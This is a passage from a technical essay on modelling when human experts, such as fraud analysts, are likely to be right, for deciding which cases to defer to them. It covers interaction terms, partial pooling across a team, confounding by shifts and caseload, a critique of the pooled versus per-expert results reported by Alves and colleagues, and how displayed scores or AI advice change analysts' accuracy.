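The features cancel, so if a_j is larger than a_k, expert j has a higher score than expert k on every case. The logistic function always rises with the score, so expert j also has the higher probability. The model therefore ranks the experts in the same order on every case. Replacing b·x with a deep neural network f(x) doesn't change this, because f(x) cancels too.

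Suppose two analysts have opposite specialities. Half of the alerts point to a stolen identity (x = 0) and half to money laundering (x = 1), and each analyst has many records of both kinds. The table gives the true chance of being right and the output of the best-fitting model with an added constant:

| | Stolen identity, true | Stolen identity, model | Laundering, true | Laundering, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
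| Analyst 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Analyst 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The model correctly estimates each analyst's overall accuracy, 0.75 and 0.78, and the average accuracy for each kind of alert. But it predicts that analyst 2 will be more accurate on every alert, so using it to choose between the two would make 78% of the answers right. Sending each alert to the specialist would raise that to (0.90 + 0.96)/2, or 93%. More records would not help, because no values of a_1, a_2 and b can produce the true pattern, in which each analyst is better at one kind of alert.

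With an interaction, the model fits all four probabilities exactly:

g(x, 1) = 2.20 − 1.79x
g(x, 2) = 0.41 + 2.77x.

The two lines cross at x = 0.39. If x were a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no feature, these formulas would assign alerts with x below 0.39 to analyst 1 and alerts with x above 0.39 to analyst 2.

More elaborate models can have the same limit without anyone noticing. If every tree in a LightGBM model splits only on the expert's index or only on the features, the sum of the trees is again a_j + f(x). To avoid this, at least some trees have to split on both. Giving each expert a learned vector doesn't help either if the vector is just concatenated with the features in a linear model, because the score is then b·x + c·v_j, and c·v_j is a single number for each expert, however long the vector is.

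Educational testers aim for a model that ranks people in the same order on every question. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, sets the log-odds of a right answer to the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, so a person's ability adds the same constant on every question. Rasch wanted the comparison of two people not to depend on which questions they were given, and called this specific objectivity. *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* quotes the definition from a 1977 memo. Examiners need this property to compare candidates who sat different papers, but it rules out what matters when dividing alerts among specialists, which is that one specialist may be better on some alerts and worse on others.

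A model with an added constant can still indicate which cases to defer and where the better analyst makes the most difference. Suppose one analyst's constant is higher by 1. Their probabilities of being right might be 0.73 and 0.50 on a hard alert, and 0.98 and 0.95 on an easy one, so if the better analyst has time for only one of the two alerts, that analyst should take the hard one. However, this pattern comes from the shape of the logistic curve, and nobody has checked whether these two analysts really differ more on hard alerts.

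The fixed order may also be roughly true. Liu and colleagues define a dominant expert as one who is at least as accurate as every teammate for every true label, and more accurate for at least one. A team with a dominant expert loses no accuracy by always ranking that expert first.

The evidence on how much real experts specialise is mixed. Herde and colleagues simulated ten annotators, some of whom were good only at certain classes or certain regions of the data, and predicted when each would be right. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and on wrong answers. A version with one fixed accuracy per person scored 0.500, no better than chance. Versions that let accuracy vary with the features of the case scored about 0.70 on two datasets and 0.65 on a third. This improvement is to be expected, because the researchers built the specialities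 into the simulation.

Results with real annotators were less clear. In *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) had 20 people tell apart 15 kinds of easily confused animals in photographs. They then trained classifiers on the answers with methods that also estimate how reliable each person is. Methods that let a person's reliability vary from photo to photo were not consistently better than those that let it vary only by species. The researchers suspect that the more detailed models are harder to train. The test measured the quality of the classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about predicting who will be right, but it suggests that an interaction between expert and case is worth including only if there are enough records to estimate it.

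### An index or a description

Instead of an index, the model can take a description d_j of the person, giving q(x, d_j). For a radiologist, Tailor and colleagues suggest years of practice, certifications, training and the quality of past diagnoses. (A small sample of past answers, called a context set, can also serve as a description, and a later section covers it.)

An index can capture anything that sets an expert apart, including habits that nobody thought to write down. With a description, two radiologists who both have ten years of practice and the same training get the same prediction on any given case, even if one is far better at reading chest images. But a description is useful as soon as someone joins, because the model can treat a new analyst like existing staff with similar backgrounds. A new index has no records behind it, so the model's output for it comes from a default setting,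 and with one model per expert, there is no model yet for the newcomer.

Handling someone leaving is much easier. The assignment step stops considering that person, and with an index or separate models, the predictions about the other experts can stay as they are. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) goes further and makes the set of available experts an input to the system. But its experts still come from a fixed pool, so it handles days off but not new staff.

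In a simulation with 100 annotators, Herde and colleagues trained a model on answers from 75 and used it to predict the accuracy of the other 25 from descriptions alone. The predictions were better than chance. But the descriptions included each simulated annotator's actual accuracy on each class and each cluster of cases, which no employer has for a new recruit.

The animal study used more realistic descriptions, drawn from questionnaires, tutorials and statistics on how people worked. Herde and colleagues found that annotators' accuracy correlated strongly with how well they answered technical questions about wildlife and how consistently they labelled repeated images. Both measures are closer to test results than to biographical details. Adding the descriptions changed the trained classifier's accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.1 percentage points across seven versions of the data, and each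 change was smaller than the variation between training runs. Each annotator had already given hundreds or thousands of answers, so a questionnaire probably had little to add.

A model that uses descriptions of experts also needs data from many people, not just many answers. Nine analysts with 2,900 records each provide 26,100 records but only nine examples of how years of practice relate to accuracy. If all nine have different lengths of service, a flexible model can use "6 years" as another name for analyst 3. It will then predict well for the current team, but its predictions for a newcomer with six years of practice will reflect analyst 3's strengths and weaknesses.

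A model can combine the two, for example by setting a_j = c·d_j + r_j, where r_j is the part of a person's record that the description does not explain. r_j starts at zero for a newcomer.

### What the index picks up besides skill

A model trained on the index estimates how often a person has been right, under the conditions in which that person has worked. Suppose analysts 5 and 6 are equally skilled. Both are right on 90% of alerts by day and 80% at night, when they are tired. Analyst 5 works 80% of the time on day shifts and analyst 6 works 80% of the time on night shifts. If the records don't include the shift, the model will learn

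Analyst 5: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88
Analyst 6: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.82.

These predictions are better than giving both analysts 0.85, as long as the rota stays the same. If the analysts swap shifts, both predictions are off by 6 percentage points, in opposite directions. The 6-point difference is also wrong as a judgement of the two analysts.

Adding the shift to x solves the problem here because both analysts have worked both shifts. It wouldn't if analyst 6 had worked all the night shifts and no day shifts. Training could then raise the constant for nights by any amount and lower a_6 by the same amount without changing any prediction for the existing records, so no number of such records could separate the analyst's effect from the effect of the night shift.

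The site can also affect an expert's constant. A radiologist may get a low constant because their hospital's old scanner produces poor images. If the radiologist moves to a hospital with a better scanner, the model will still apply the low constant. Adding a measure of image sharpness to the features would let the model attribute at least some of the errors to the scanner.

Differences in caseload can even reverse the ranking of experts. Suppose a senior analyst is right on 95% of ordinary alerts and 75% of the difficult ones that colleagues escalate. The colleagues would be less accurate on both, at 90% and 60%. But if three quarters of the senior analyst's alerts are difficult, the senior analyst's overall accuracy is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.80, while colleagues who see only ordinary alerts score 0.90. If the records don't show which alerts were difficult, the model ranks the senior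 analyst last.

While the old routine lasts, 0.80 is a fair forecast of the senior analyst's results. The forecast fails once the bank uses the model to assign alerts, because the model outputs 0.80 for an ordinary alert on which the senior analyst has a 0.95 chance of being right. The bank will then assign those alerts to less accurate colleagues. An index that stands in for circumstances is least reliable when the model's output changes those circumstances.

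Alves and colleagues point out that deferral can create this kind of caseload by sending the hardest cases to the most skilled people, whose measured performance then drops. This worries them because employers routinely evaluate analysts. A human expertise model can account for difficulty if the features show which cases are hard, but a manager who compares plain accuracy figures cannot. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst randomly chosen cases, so that people can be compared on a similar mix of cases. Correcting records that already have uneven caseloads is a separate problem, discussed later. Night analysts would still answer their random cases at night, so a fair evaluation would also need to compare people on the same shifts.

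## Sharing data across a team

Suppose a bank has ten answers from a recently hired analyst and about 2,900 from each of eight others. It can estimate the new analyst's accuracy from the ten answers alone (no pooling), from everyone's answers together (full pooling), or from a mixture of the two (partial pooling). Fitting a separate model for each expert is no pooling, and fitting an identity-blind model is full pooling. Despite its name, a pooled model with an expert index usually does partial pooling, because it uses everyone's records but can still make different predictions for different analysts.

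The same problem arises outside expert modeling. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) compares all three kinds of model on records of when young psychiatric patients with autism become aggressive. Full pooling ignores the differences between patients, which the study treats as the extreme case of underfitting. Separate models assume that one patient's record holds no information about another's, and their estimates can break down when an observation session contains no outbursts. Similarly, a separate model gives an analyst who has been right ten times out of ten an estimated accuracy of 1, and one later mistake makes the log loss infinite.

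### Why both extremes fail

For now, we ignore the features of the case and consider only each analyst's overall accuracy. Suppose true accuracies across a large team average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.087.

An analyst's own record gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of their accuracy. Someone with a true accuracy of 0.80 will get exactly 6 out of 10 right about 9% of the time and all 10 right about 11% of the time, so estimates of 0.60 and 1.00 can easily come from equally good analysts. Full pooling, which assigns every analyst the team mean, avoids this noise but doesn't correct its estimate as an analyst's record grows. If the team mean is 0.80 and an analyst's true accuracy is 0.60, full pooling estimates 0.80 for that analyst after ten answers and still does after ten thousand.

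The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate across such a team. The last column gives the error for partial pooling, using a formula derived below.

| Answers per analyst | Own record only | Team mean only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.087 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.036 |
| 500 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.017 |

Relying only on an analyst's own record is worse than ignoring it when the record has fewer than 20 answers, and better when it has more. Partial pooling is at least as good as either approach, but by 500 answers it has almost no advantage over the analyst's own record.

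Full pooling does more harm when experts are good at different things. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) simulated ten experts on CIFAR-10, each always right on some of the ten categories and always wrong on the rest. The classifier alone was 76.3% accurate. When each expert knew five categories, a deferral system that could not tell the experts apart was 3.8 percentage points less accurate than the classifier, while two versions that took a sample of the expert's past answers as input were 4.9 and 4.4 points more accurate. When each expert knew eight categories, the system that could not tell them apart gained 9.3 points over the classifier, and the other two gained 12.7 and 12.9. Real experts are rarely so extreme, so a bank would probably see smaller gaps.

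### A team mean worth 20 answers

Partial pooling needs a rule for how much weight the team should get. The beta-binomial model gives a simple one. Let p be an analyst's true accuracy. Before looking at this analyst's answers, we describe what we expect from a member of the team with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

Its mean is α/(α + β). Setting α = 16 and β = 4 gives a mean of 0.80 and the standard deviation of 0.087 used above. If the analyst then gets s answers right out of n, the probability of that record is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives

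p^(α + s − 1) × (1 − p)^(β + n − s − 1).

This is another beta distribution, with s added to α and n − s added to β, so the new estimate is

(α + s) / (α + β + n).

The team's data has the same effect on an analyst's estimate as adding 20 earlier answers, 16 of them right, to the analyst's record. An analyst with 6 right out of 10 gets (16 + 6)/30 = 0.73, which is closer to the team mean of 0.80 than to the analyst's own 0.60. An analyst with 300 right out of 500 has also been right 60% of the time but gets (16 + 300)/520 = 0.61, because the analyst's 500 answers outweigh the 20 from the team.

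The same formula can be written as a weighted average,

n/(n + 20) × own accuracy + 20/(n + 20) × team mean,

so the analyst's own record has a third of the weight after 10 answers and 96% after 500.

The figure of 20 depends on how much the analysts differ. If the team mean is m and the standard deviation between analysts is σ, the team mean counts as much as m(1 − m)/σ² − 1 answers. If σ were 0.028, the analysts would be nearly interchangeable and the team mean would count as much as about 200 answers. If σ were 0.23, some analysts would be excellent and others very poor, and it would count as much as only about 2.

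A bank has to estimate this spread from its own records, but the standard deviation of the analysts' observed accuracies is too high, because luck spreads them out further than their true accuracies. With ten answers each, it would be about 0.15, and using that figure would give the team mean the weight of 6 answers instead of 20. A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating the spread and the individual accuracies together, allowing for the noise in each record.

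Nine analysts are also a small sample for estimating the spread. Even if their true accuracies were known, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about a quarter, and the team mean could count as much as anywhere from 12 to 36 answers. This doesn't change the result much. The estimate for an analyst with 6 right out of 10 would be 0.71 if the team mean counted as 12 answers and 0.76 if it counted as 36.

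*Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) compares hierarchical and non-hierarchical estimates of how well people identify bird species. The hierarchical estimates had much lower errors when each person had provided few labels, and their intervals contained the true skill more often. The gap narrowed as labels accumulated, as expected from the formula. With few labels, a simpler model of the birds that ignored the tendency of some species to occur together did better, even when species did occur together.

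### Pooling how people respond to features

The correctness probability depends on the case as well as the analyst, so we need to pool more than overall accuracy. The logistic model from the previous section,

g(x, j) = a_j + b_j·x,

gives each analyst a constant and a set of weights on the features. A hierarchical version adds the assumption that the constants come from a normal distribution with mean μ_a and standard deviation σ_a, and that the weights on each feature come from another, with mean μ_b and standard deviation σ_b. The means describe a typical analyst, and the standard deviations describe how much analysts differ.

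Finding the most probable constants and weights then amounts to minimising the total log loss plus a penalty,

Σ_j [(a_j − μ_a)²/(2σ_a²) + (b_j − μ_b)²/(2σ_b²)],

with one term like the second for every feature. (The penalty is the negative logarithm of the normal densities, without the parts that don't depend on a_j or b_j.) As the standard deviations approach zero, any departure from the typical analyst becomes prohibitively expensive, and the model becomes identity-blind. When they are very large, the penalty vanishes and the analysts have separate models. The log loss is a sum over records while the penalty stays the same size, so a longer record pulls an analyst further from the average.

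The model can rely on colleagues' data more for some estimates than for others. Suppose an analyst has answered enough ordinary alerts that we can treat their 90% accuracy on them as known, but has seen only five money-laundering alerts and got two right. Across the team, laundering lowers the log-odds of being right by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between analysts. The analyst's own laundering record alone would put their accuracy on these alerts at 40%. Subtracting the team's average effect from the analyst's log-odds of 2.20 on ordinary alerts would put it at 77%. Minimising the loss plus the penalty gives 70%, because the model uses the analyst's own record for ordinary alerts but relies mostly on colleagues' data for the effect of laundering.

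Researchers often use this kind of model to analyse human performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on novices who attempted five tasks with a language model or with only the internet. The researchers fitted two statistical models of individual success, both with a term for each participant's skill. One estimated each task separately and the other partially pooled the tasks. They chose the second because it predicted better in cross-validation. This supports pooling across tasks but doesn't test whether pooling across people helps, because both models already did that.

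The same approach works for confusion matrices. The Dawid–Skene model estimates one for each rater, usually without knowing the true labels. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) describes a hierarchical version as a compromise between modelling each rater separately and treating them all as one. Each cell of the matrix has its own mean and standard deviation across the team, so the model can fit a team whose analysts miss fraud at similar rates but refuse honest customers at very different rates. A 2018 study by Paun and colleagues found that the hierarchical version generally made better predictions than the original.

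### Separating ability from difficulty

Sharing also helps when people have answered different cases. A low score can mean a weak analyst or a hard set of alerts, and item response theory, which grew out of educational testing, estimates the two together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model of the previous section, the probability that person j answers item i correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − δ_i))),

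where θ_j is the person's ability and δ_i the item's difficulty. Everyone's answers contribute to the estimate of an item's difficulty, and that estimate then affects how much credit a person gets for answering it correctly.

In the earlier example, the senior analyst was right on 95% of ordinary alerts and 75% of difficult ones, while the colleagues saw only ordinary alerts and were right on 90% of them. If the records now show which alerts were difficult, the senior analyst's results can be used to predict how the colleagues would do on difficult alerts. In log-odds, the senior analyst scores 2.94 on ordinary alerts and 1.10 on difficult ones, a drop of 1.84. The colleagues score 2.20 on ordinary alerts, so the same drop would give them 0.36 on difficult ones, or a probability of 0.59. Their true accuracy in the example was 0.60. The prediction was accurate because the colleagues' log-odds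 happened to fall by about as much as the senior analyst's. If the colleagues had been particularly weak on difficult alerts, the prediction would have been too high.

GLAD, published by Whitehill and colleagues in 2009, adapts the idea to people who label data. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) describes it as a version of item response theory that works without known answers. As set out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the probability of a correct label is

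1 / (1 + e^(−α_j β_i)),

where α_j is ability and a higher β_i means an easier item. Ability and ease multiply each other here. A person with an ability of 2 has a 0.88 chance of being right on an item with an ease of 1 and a 0.55 chance at an ease of 0.1. As items get harder, everyone approaches 0.5, which is what guessing achieves on a yes-or-no question. In the Rasch model the chance approaches zero. That would suit expertly forged documents, which can fool good analysts more often than not, while GLAD suits alerts that simply contain too little information. Like the Rasch model, GLAD ranks people in the same order on every item, as long as the ease is positive.

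Thousands of candidates answer each exam question, but a fraud alert typically gets only one answer. One answer isn't enough to tell whether the alert was hard or the analyst was careless, and estimating a separate difficulty for each past alert doesn't help with a new one. A human expertise model therefore has to predict difficulty from the features, using a function f(x) in place of −δ_i. The Rasch model then becomes a_j + f(x), which is the model with an added constant. Studies with repeated answers to the same case can estimate a separate term for each case. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, uses a hierarchical regression with a term for each case within each dataset to compare the accuracy of people alone, people with AI advice, and a combination of independent judgments.

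### Boosted trees without a prior

The pooled model that Alves and colleagues built in LightGBM starts with one constant prediction for all records, then adds small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors. It does not include a distribution of analysts. Two analysts get different predictions for the same alert only after a tree splits on the expert index. Splits on the features use everyone's records, so the patterns they capture apply to the whole team unless a later tree adjusts the predictions for particular analysts.

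A tree is more likely to make such an exception the more it would reduce the total log loss. Suppose the model currently predicts 0.80 for an analyst who has been right 60% of the time. Correcting the prediction to 0.60 reduces the total loss by about 1 if the record is 6 out of 10, and by about 52 if it is 300 out of 500. The split on this analyst is likely to be among the best available with 500 records, but with ten, some split on a feature will usually reduce the loss more. Alves and colleagues also set a minimum number of records for each final group in a tree, between 5 and 100, and a minimum above ten rules out a group of ten.

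Even a tree that isolates the analyst's ten answers makes only part of the correction. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves the prediction from 0.80 to 0.78. After four such trees the prediction reaches 0.73, which happens to match the beta-binomial estimate, and after twenty it reaches 0.62. Stopping early therefore leaves the analyst's prediction close to the team's. Trees can also group a few analysts, who then share data with one another much more than with the rest of the team.

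The amount of sharing thus depends on the number of trees, the learning rate and the minimum group size. Alves and colleagues tried 120 combinations of these and other settings and kept the one with the lowest weighted log loss on a later month of alerts. This is practical, but nobody can tell from the chosen settings how many of an analyst's own answers the team's data is equivalent to. The settings are also the same for all analysts, so if people with long records dominate the validation month, the chosen settings may be wrong for someone with a short record.

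### When sharing hurts

Partial pooling reduces the average error across a team, but it can make the estimates worse for an unusual person. Suppose an analyst with a true accuracy of 0.50 is on the team whose mean of 0.80 counts as 20 answers. After ten answers, the estimate will average (16 + 5)/30 = 0.70. If the classifier has a 0.65 chance of being right on an alert, the bank will typically send the alert to the analyst and lose 15 percentage points of accuracy. The typical error of the pooled estimate for this analyst is 0.21, compared with 0.16 for an estimate from the analyst's own record. The average estimate takes 100 answers to fall to 0.55. Pooling also underestimates unusually good analysts, so they get too few alerts.

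A distribution with heavier tails than the normal reduces this problem, because it gives very unusual analysts a higher probability and so pulls their estimates less strongly toward the team average. Another remedy is to look for groups of similar analysts. *Truth Inference at Scale* describes a method that assumes a fixed number of clusters of workers, with similar confusion matrices within each cluster. The method estimates who belongs to which cluster jointly with its other unknowns.

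A large group's answers can outweigh a small group's. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) predicted how three experts and five crowdworkers would compare pairs of text summaries, choosing the first, the second or a tie. Using only the other people's answers and an estimate of each person's habits, the method predicted 68.9% of the crowdworkers' answers but 43.7% of the experts'. Adding a language model's judgments raised the experts' figure to 65.3% and lowered the crowdworkers' to 42.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first result to the crowd majority, which dominated the method's estimate of the right answer.

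Their task had no true labels, so a majority could change what counted as right. In fraud detection the truth usually comes from outside the team, which avoids that problem, but a majority can still set the average towards which everyone else's estimates are pulled. Suppose a team has five junior analysts with accuracies of 0.60 and three senior ones with 0.90. The team mean is 0.71, and with this much spread between analysts it carries as much weight as about nine answers. A new senior analyst who gets 9 out of 10 right is therefore estimated at 0.81. Pulling the estimate towards the senior mean instead would give 0.90. The hierarchical logistic model can do this by giving each grade its own μ_a, provided that the bank records grades and that they are related to accuracy.

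A boosted-tree model counts every record equally, so a person with many records can skew its predictions for everyone else. If one analyst supplies 20,000 of 24,000 records, the trees will first learn which features make a case difficult for that analyst, and apply them to the whole team. In a hierarchical model, by contrast, a person's influence on the team average levels off once there are enough records to estimate that person's accuracy well.

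### Nine synthetic analysts in six scenarios

Alves and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a pooled human expertise model with one model per expert. They used a million synthetic bank account applications, generated from real ones, and nine synthetic analysts whose chance of error varied with the features of each application. Each alert in the training records went to one randomly chosen analyst, so there were about 2,900 answers from each analyst.

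The experiments covered six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three costs. The screening model flagged either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications, and a false alarm cost 0.0114, 0.057 or 0.285 times as much as a missed fraud. Each scenario had its own team of nine analysts and 25 variations, which combined five random distributions of the training alerts with five sets of limits on how many alerts each analyst could take. The classifier and the nine analysts each had to handle roughly a tenth of the test alerts.

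The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1. The last column shows the number of variations in which the pooled system had a lower average cost than the system with separate models.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Random assignment | One model per expert | Pooled model | Pooled cheaper, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 13 |
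| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 | 19 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 24 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 21 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 25 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 24 |

The pooled system had the lower average cost in all six scenarios. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4%, close to the 8.8% calculated from the table's rounded figures for the comparison with separate models. Their significance test required at least 17 wins out of 25. The pooled system met that threshold in five scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. The test assumes independent trials, but the 25 variations in each scenario share the same nine analysts, and groups of five variations share the same training records, so the wins are weaker evidence than they would be if the trials were independent.

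The pooled and separate models differed less in their probability estimates than in their costs. Alves and colleagues calculated ROC-AUC for each analyst and averaged the results. The pooled model's average was higher in almost every scenario, but the error bars consistently overlapped. The pooled model was significantly better calibrated when a false alarm cost 0.057, and the separate models were better calibrated when it cost 0.285.

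At the lowest cost, 0.0114, ROC-AUC fell below 0.5 at both alert rates, which is worse than chance. A likely reason is that the training records contained very few examples of the mistake that mattered most, missed fraud. Missed frauds made up 0.3% of the analysts' answers in these scenarios, or about nine of each analyst's 2,900, but accounted for more than 40% of the total weight of all errors.

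This also suggests why pooling might help even with 2,900 answers per person. The models had to learn how each analyst's errors varied with many features, mostly from rare and heavily weighted cases. If they only had to estimate overall accuracy, the beta-binomial formula would put 99% of the weight on the analyst's own record, and pooling would hardly matter.

Alves and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller training samples at the middle cost, 0.057. Costs rose considerably for both systems, but the pooled system did about as well as the separate models or better at every sample size.

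### Pooling or better assignment?

Alves and colleagues concluded that modelling the team jointly has benefits. But the two systems also assigned alerts differently. The system with separate models sent each alert to the analyst with the highest estimated probability of being right among those who still had capacity. The pooled system chose the assignments for a whole batch of alerts at once, to get the best total.

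That difference alone can be large. Suppose analysts A and B can each take one of two alerts. A has a 0.90 chance of being right on either alert, while B has a 0.85 chance on the first and a 0.50 chance on the second. Assigning the alerts in order gives the first to A and leaves the second for B, for an expected 1.40 right answers. Assigning them together gives the first to B and the second to A, for 1.75. Both methods use the same probabilities, so the gain doesn't come from a better human expertise model.

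Several of the results seem to come more from how alerts were assigned than from pooling data. When the cost of a false alarm was set to 0.285, the separate models were better calibrated, yet their system had a higher cost in 24 of 25 variations at both alert rates. The largest relative reduction in cost, 15%, came in a scenario where ROC-AUC was below 0.5. In three of the six scenarios, the system with separate models did no better than random assignment. Giving alerts to the best analysts first until they reached their limit could easily produce that result, since every analyst had to take a fixed share and the later alerts went to whoever was left.

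Pooling may still have helped. The pooled model may have been better at telling which of two analysts is more likely to be right on the same alert, which ROC-AUC for a single analyst doesn't measure. The advantage of pooling should grow as records become scarcer, so the experiments with less data could have provided some evidence, but Alves and colleagues do not report that the advantage grew.

For the scenario with 5% of legitimate applications flagged and a false-alarm cost of 0.057, the published results fill only two of the four cells needed to separate the explanations:

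| | Next-best analyst | Whole batch at once |
|---|---|---|
| One model per expert | 3.63 | not reported |
| Pooled model | not reported | 3.40 |

The difference between rows within a column would be the effect of pooling, and the difference between columns within a row would be the effect of assignment. The 0.23 difference between the two known cells combines both effects.

Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, built a system of the type missing from the top right, with one model per expert and the batch assignment of Alves and colleagues. But Pearson designed the models to handle alerts unlike those in the training data. The less familiar an alert is, the further the system moves the model's score for an analyst towards the log-odds of that analyst's average accuracy. If the score is 2.20 (a probability of 0.90), the analyst's average accuracy is 0.75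 (log-odds of 1.10) and the familiarity of the alert is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted score is 0.3 × 2.20 + 0.7 × 1.10 = 1.43, or a probability of 0.81. This is partial pooling across one person's cases instead of across people. Because of this adjustment, comparing Pearson's costs with those of the pooled system would not isolate the effect of sharing data across the team.

Alves and colleagues published their code, so filling in the top right cell would mainly require passing the separate models' probabilities to the existing batch assignment step. Until someone does this, the 8.4% should be treated as the saving from the whole system. The case for partial pooling is strongest when analysts have short records, and its support there comes more from the statistical argument and from studies such as the bird identification one than from this experiment.

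## Adding what the expert was shown

The models described so far use the features of the case and the identity of the expert. But the screen on which an analyst reads an alert may also show a fraud score, a recommended answer or a list of reasons for the alert, and any of these can change what the analyst decides. Alves and colleagues mention that a human expertise model can take such information as a further input. If e stands for what the expert saw, the extended model estimates

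P(m_j = y | x, j, e),

the probability that expert j is right on a case with features x after seeing e. The value of e might be a score of 0.83, the recommendation "reject", or a code meaning that the screen showed nothing extra. Training still uses log loss on right and wrong answers, but the bank must have kept a record of what was on the screen each time.

### When the display adds information

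Consider a score s(x) that the software computes from the features and always shows to everyone. Anyone who knows x can work out s(x), so

P(m_j = y | x, j, s(x)) = P(m_j = y | x, j).

The analysts may rely heavily on the score, but with enough records, a model without it would learn the effects of that reliance from x. In principle, then, adding the score to the model wouldn't improve its predictions.

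It can still make learning easier. A screening model may add up hundreds of small trees, and a human expertise model with 2,900 answers per analyst has little hope of reconstructing it. If analysts reject almost everything that scores above 0.9, a model with the score as an input can capture the habit with a single split. (The synthetic analysts of Alves and colleagues had errors that depended partly on such a score.)

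The display is informative when analysts see the score only some of the time. As with the helpful note in the earlier example, a model without e can only output an average of the analyst's accuracy with and without the score. The classifier may then keep alerts that an analyst who sees the score would handle better.

A score can also use features that the human expertise model lacks. A bank might buy a score from a company that tracks stolen devices, and its analyst might be right 94% of the time when this score is close to 0 or 1, but only 60% of the time when it is in the middle. Without the score, the model can't distinguish these alerts. The classifier should get the score too, or it will be at a disadvantage when the two are compared. The bank must also have the score before it assigns the alert.

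Replacing the scoring model is harder to handle. Suppose an analyst rejects every alert that scores above 0.8, investigates the rest, and is right on 75% of those investigated. The old model gave a certain kind of alert a score of 0.9, so the analyst rejected all of these alerts and was right only on the 60% that were fraudulent. The new model gives the same alerts 0.6, so the analyst investigates them and is right on 75%. A human expertise model without e will still output 0.60.

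Including e might correct this, but the old records don't guarantee that it will. They contain no alert of this kind with a score of 0.6, because the old score was fully determined by the features. The model has to extrapolate from how the analyst responds to a 0.6 on other alerts. A tree-based model may not do this, since it could have fitted the analyst's poor results by splitting on the features instead of the score.

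### Predicting the effect of a different display

A model trained on past records predicts how often an analyst will be right with the displays that were used, in the circumstances where they were used. That is enough to assign cases if nothing about the display changes. To decide whether to show or hide a score, the bank instead needs to know how often the analyst would be right if the bank chose the display.

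The two can differ a lot. Suppose an analyst has to click to see the score. Out of 100 alerts with the same recorded features, the analyst finds 60 easy, answers them without clicking and gets 54 right (90%). The other 40 look difficult, so the analyst opens the score and gets 26 right (65%). Without the score, the analyst would have got 22 of those 40 right (55%).

The extended model correctly predicts a 0.65 probability that the analyst is right on alerts with the score and 0.90 on alerts without it. A manager who took this difference to be the effect of the score would remove the score to raise accuracy, but accuracy would fall from 80% to 76%. The difference is misleading because the analyst's sense of difficulty, which isn't in x, influenced both whether the score was displayed and how accurate the analyst was.

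Let c_j(e) be 1 if expert j would be right after seeing e, and 0 otherwise. The extended model estimates the average of c_j(e) over the cases with features x in which the expert saw e, but choosing a display requires the average over all cases with features x. The two averages are equal if, among cases with the same x, the choice of display was unrelated to how well the expert would have done.

The bank can ensure this by choosing the display at random. Without randomisation, it has to assume that x includes everything that affected both the choice of display and the expert's accuracy. It also needs records of each display for each kind of case. If the software shows scores only when they exceed 0.8, there are no records of how analysts handle high-scoring alerts without the score, and statistical adjustment can't supply them. Even with randomisation, a display may affect how the expert handles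 later cases.

### Accuracy after advice

Another way to predict the effect of advice is to model what people do with it. *Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for yes-or-no decisions. Let p_H be the probability that a person is right unaided and p_AI the probability that the AI is right. People are assumed to keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. When the AI disagrees, they switch to its answer with probability h if the AI is right and f if it is wrong. If the person's errors are also independent of the AI's, accuracy after advice is

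p_H p_AI + p_H (1 − p_AI)(1 − f) + (1 − p_H) p_AI h.

The three terms cover the three ways to end up with a right answer. The table works through an example in which the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and the person follows 50% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice after a disagreement:

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Share of cases | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
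| Right | Right | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.14 | 0.14 × 0.60 = 0.084 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.24 | 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.06 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.764 |

Advice raises the person's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.764, but the AI alone would have reached 0.80. The person avoids the AI's mistakes in 8.4% of cases but gets 12% wrong by rejecting correct advice. If f stays at 0.40, the person would need to follow more than 65% of correct advice to beat the AI.

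The formula can be rearranged so that it no longer needs independence:

p_H + P(person wrong, AI right) × h − P(person right, AI wrong) × f.

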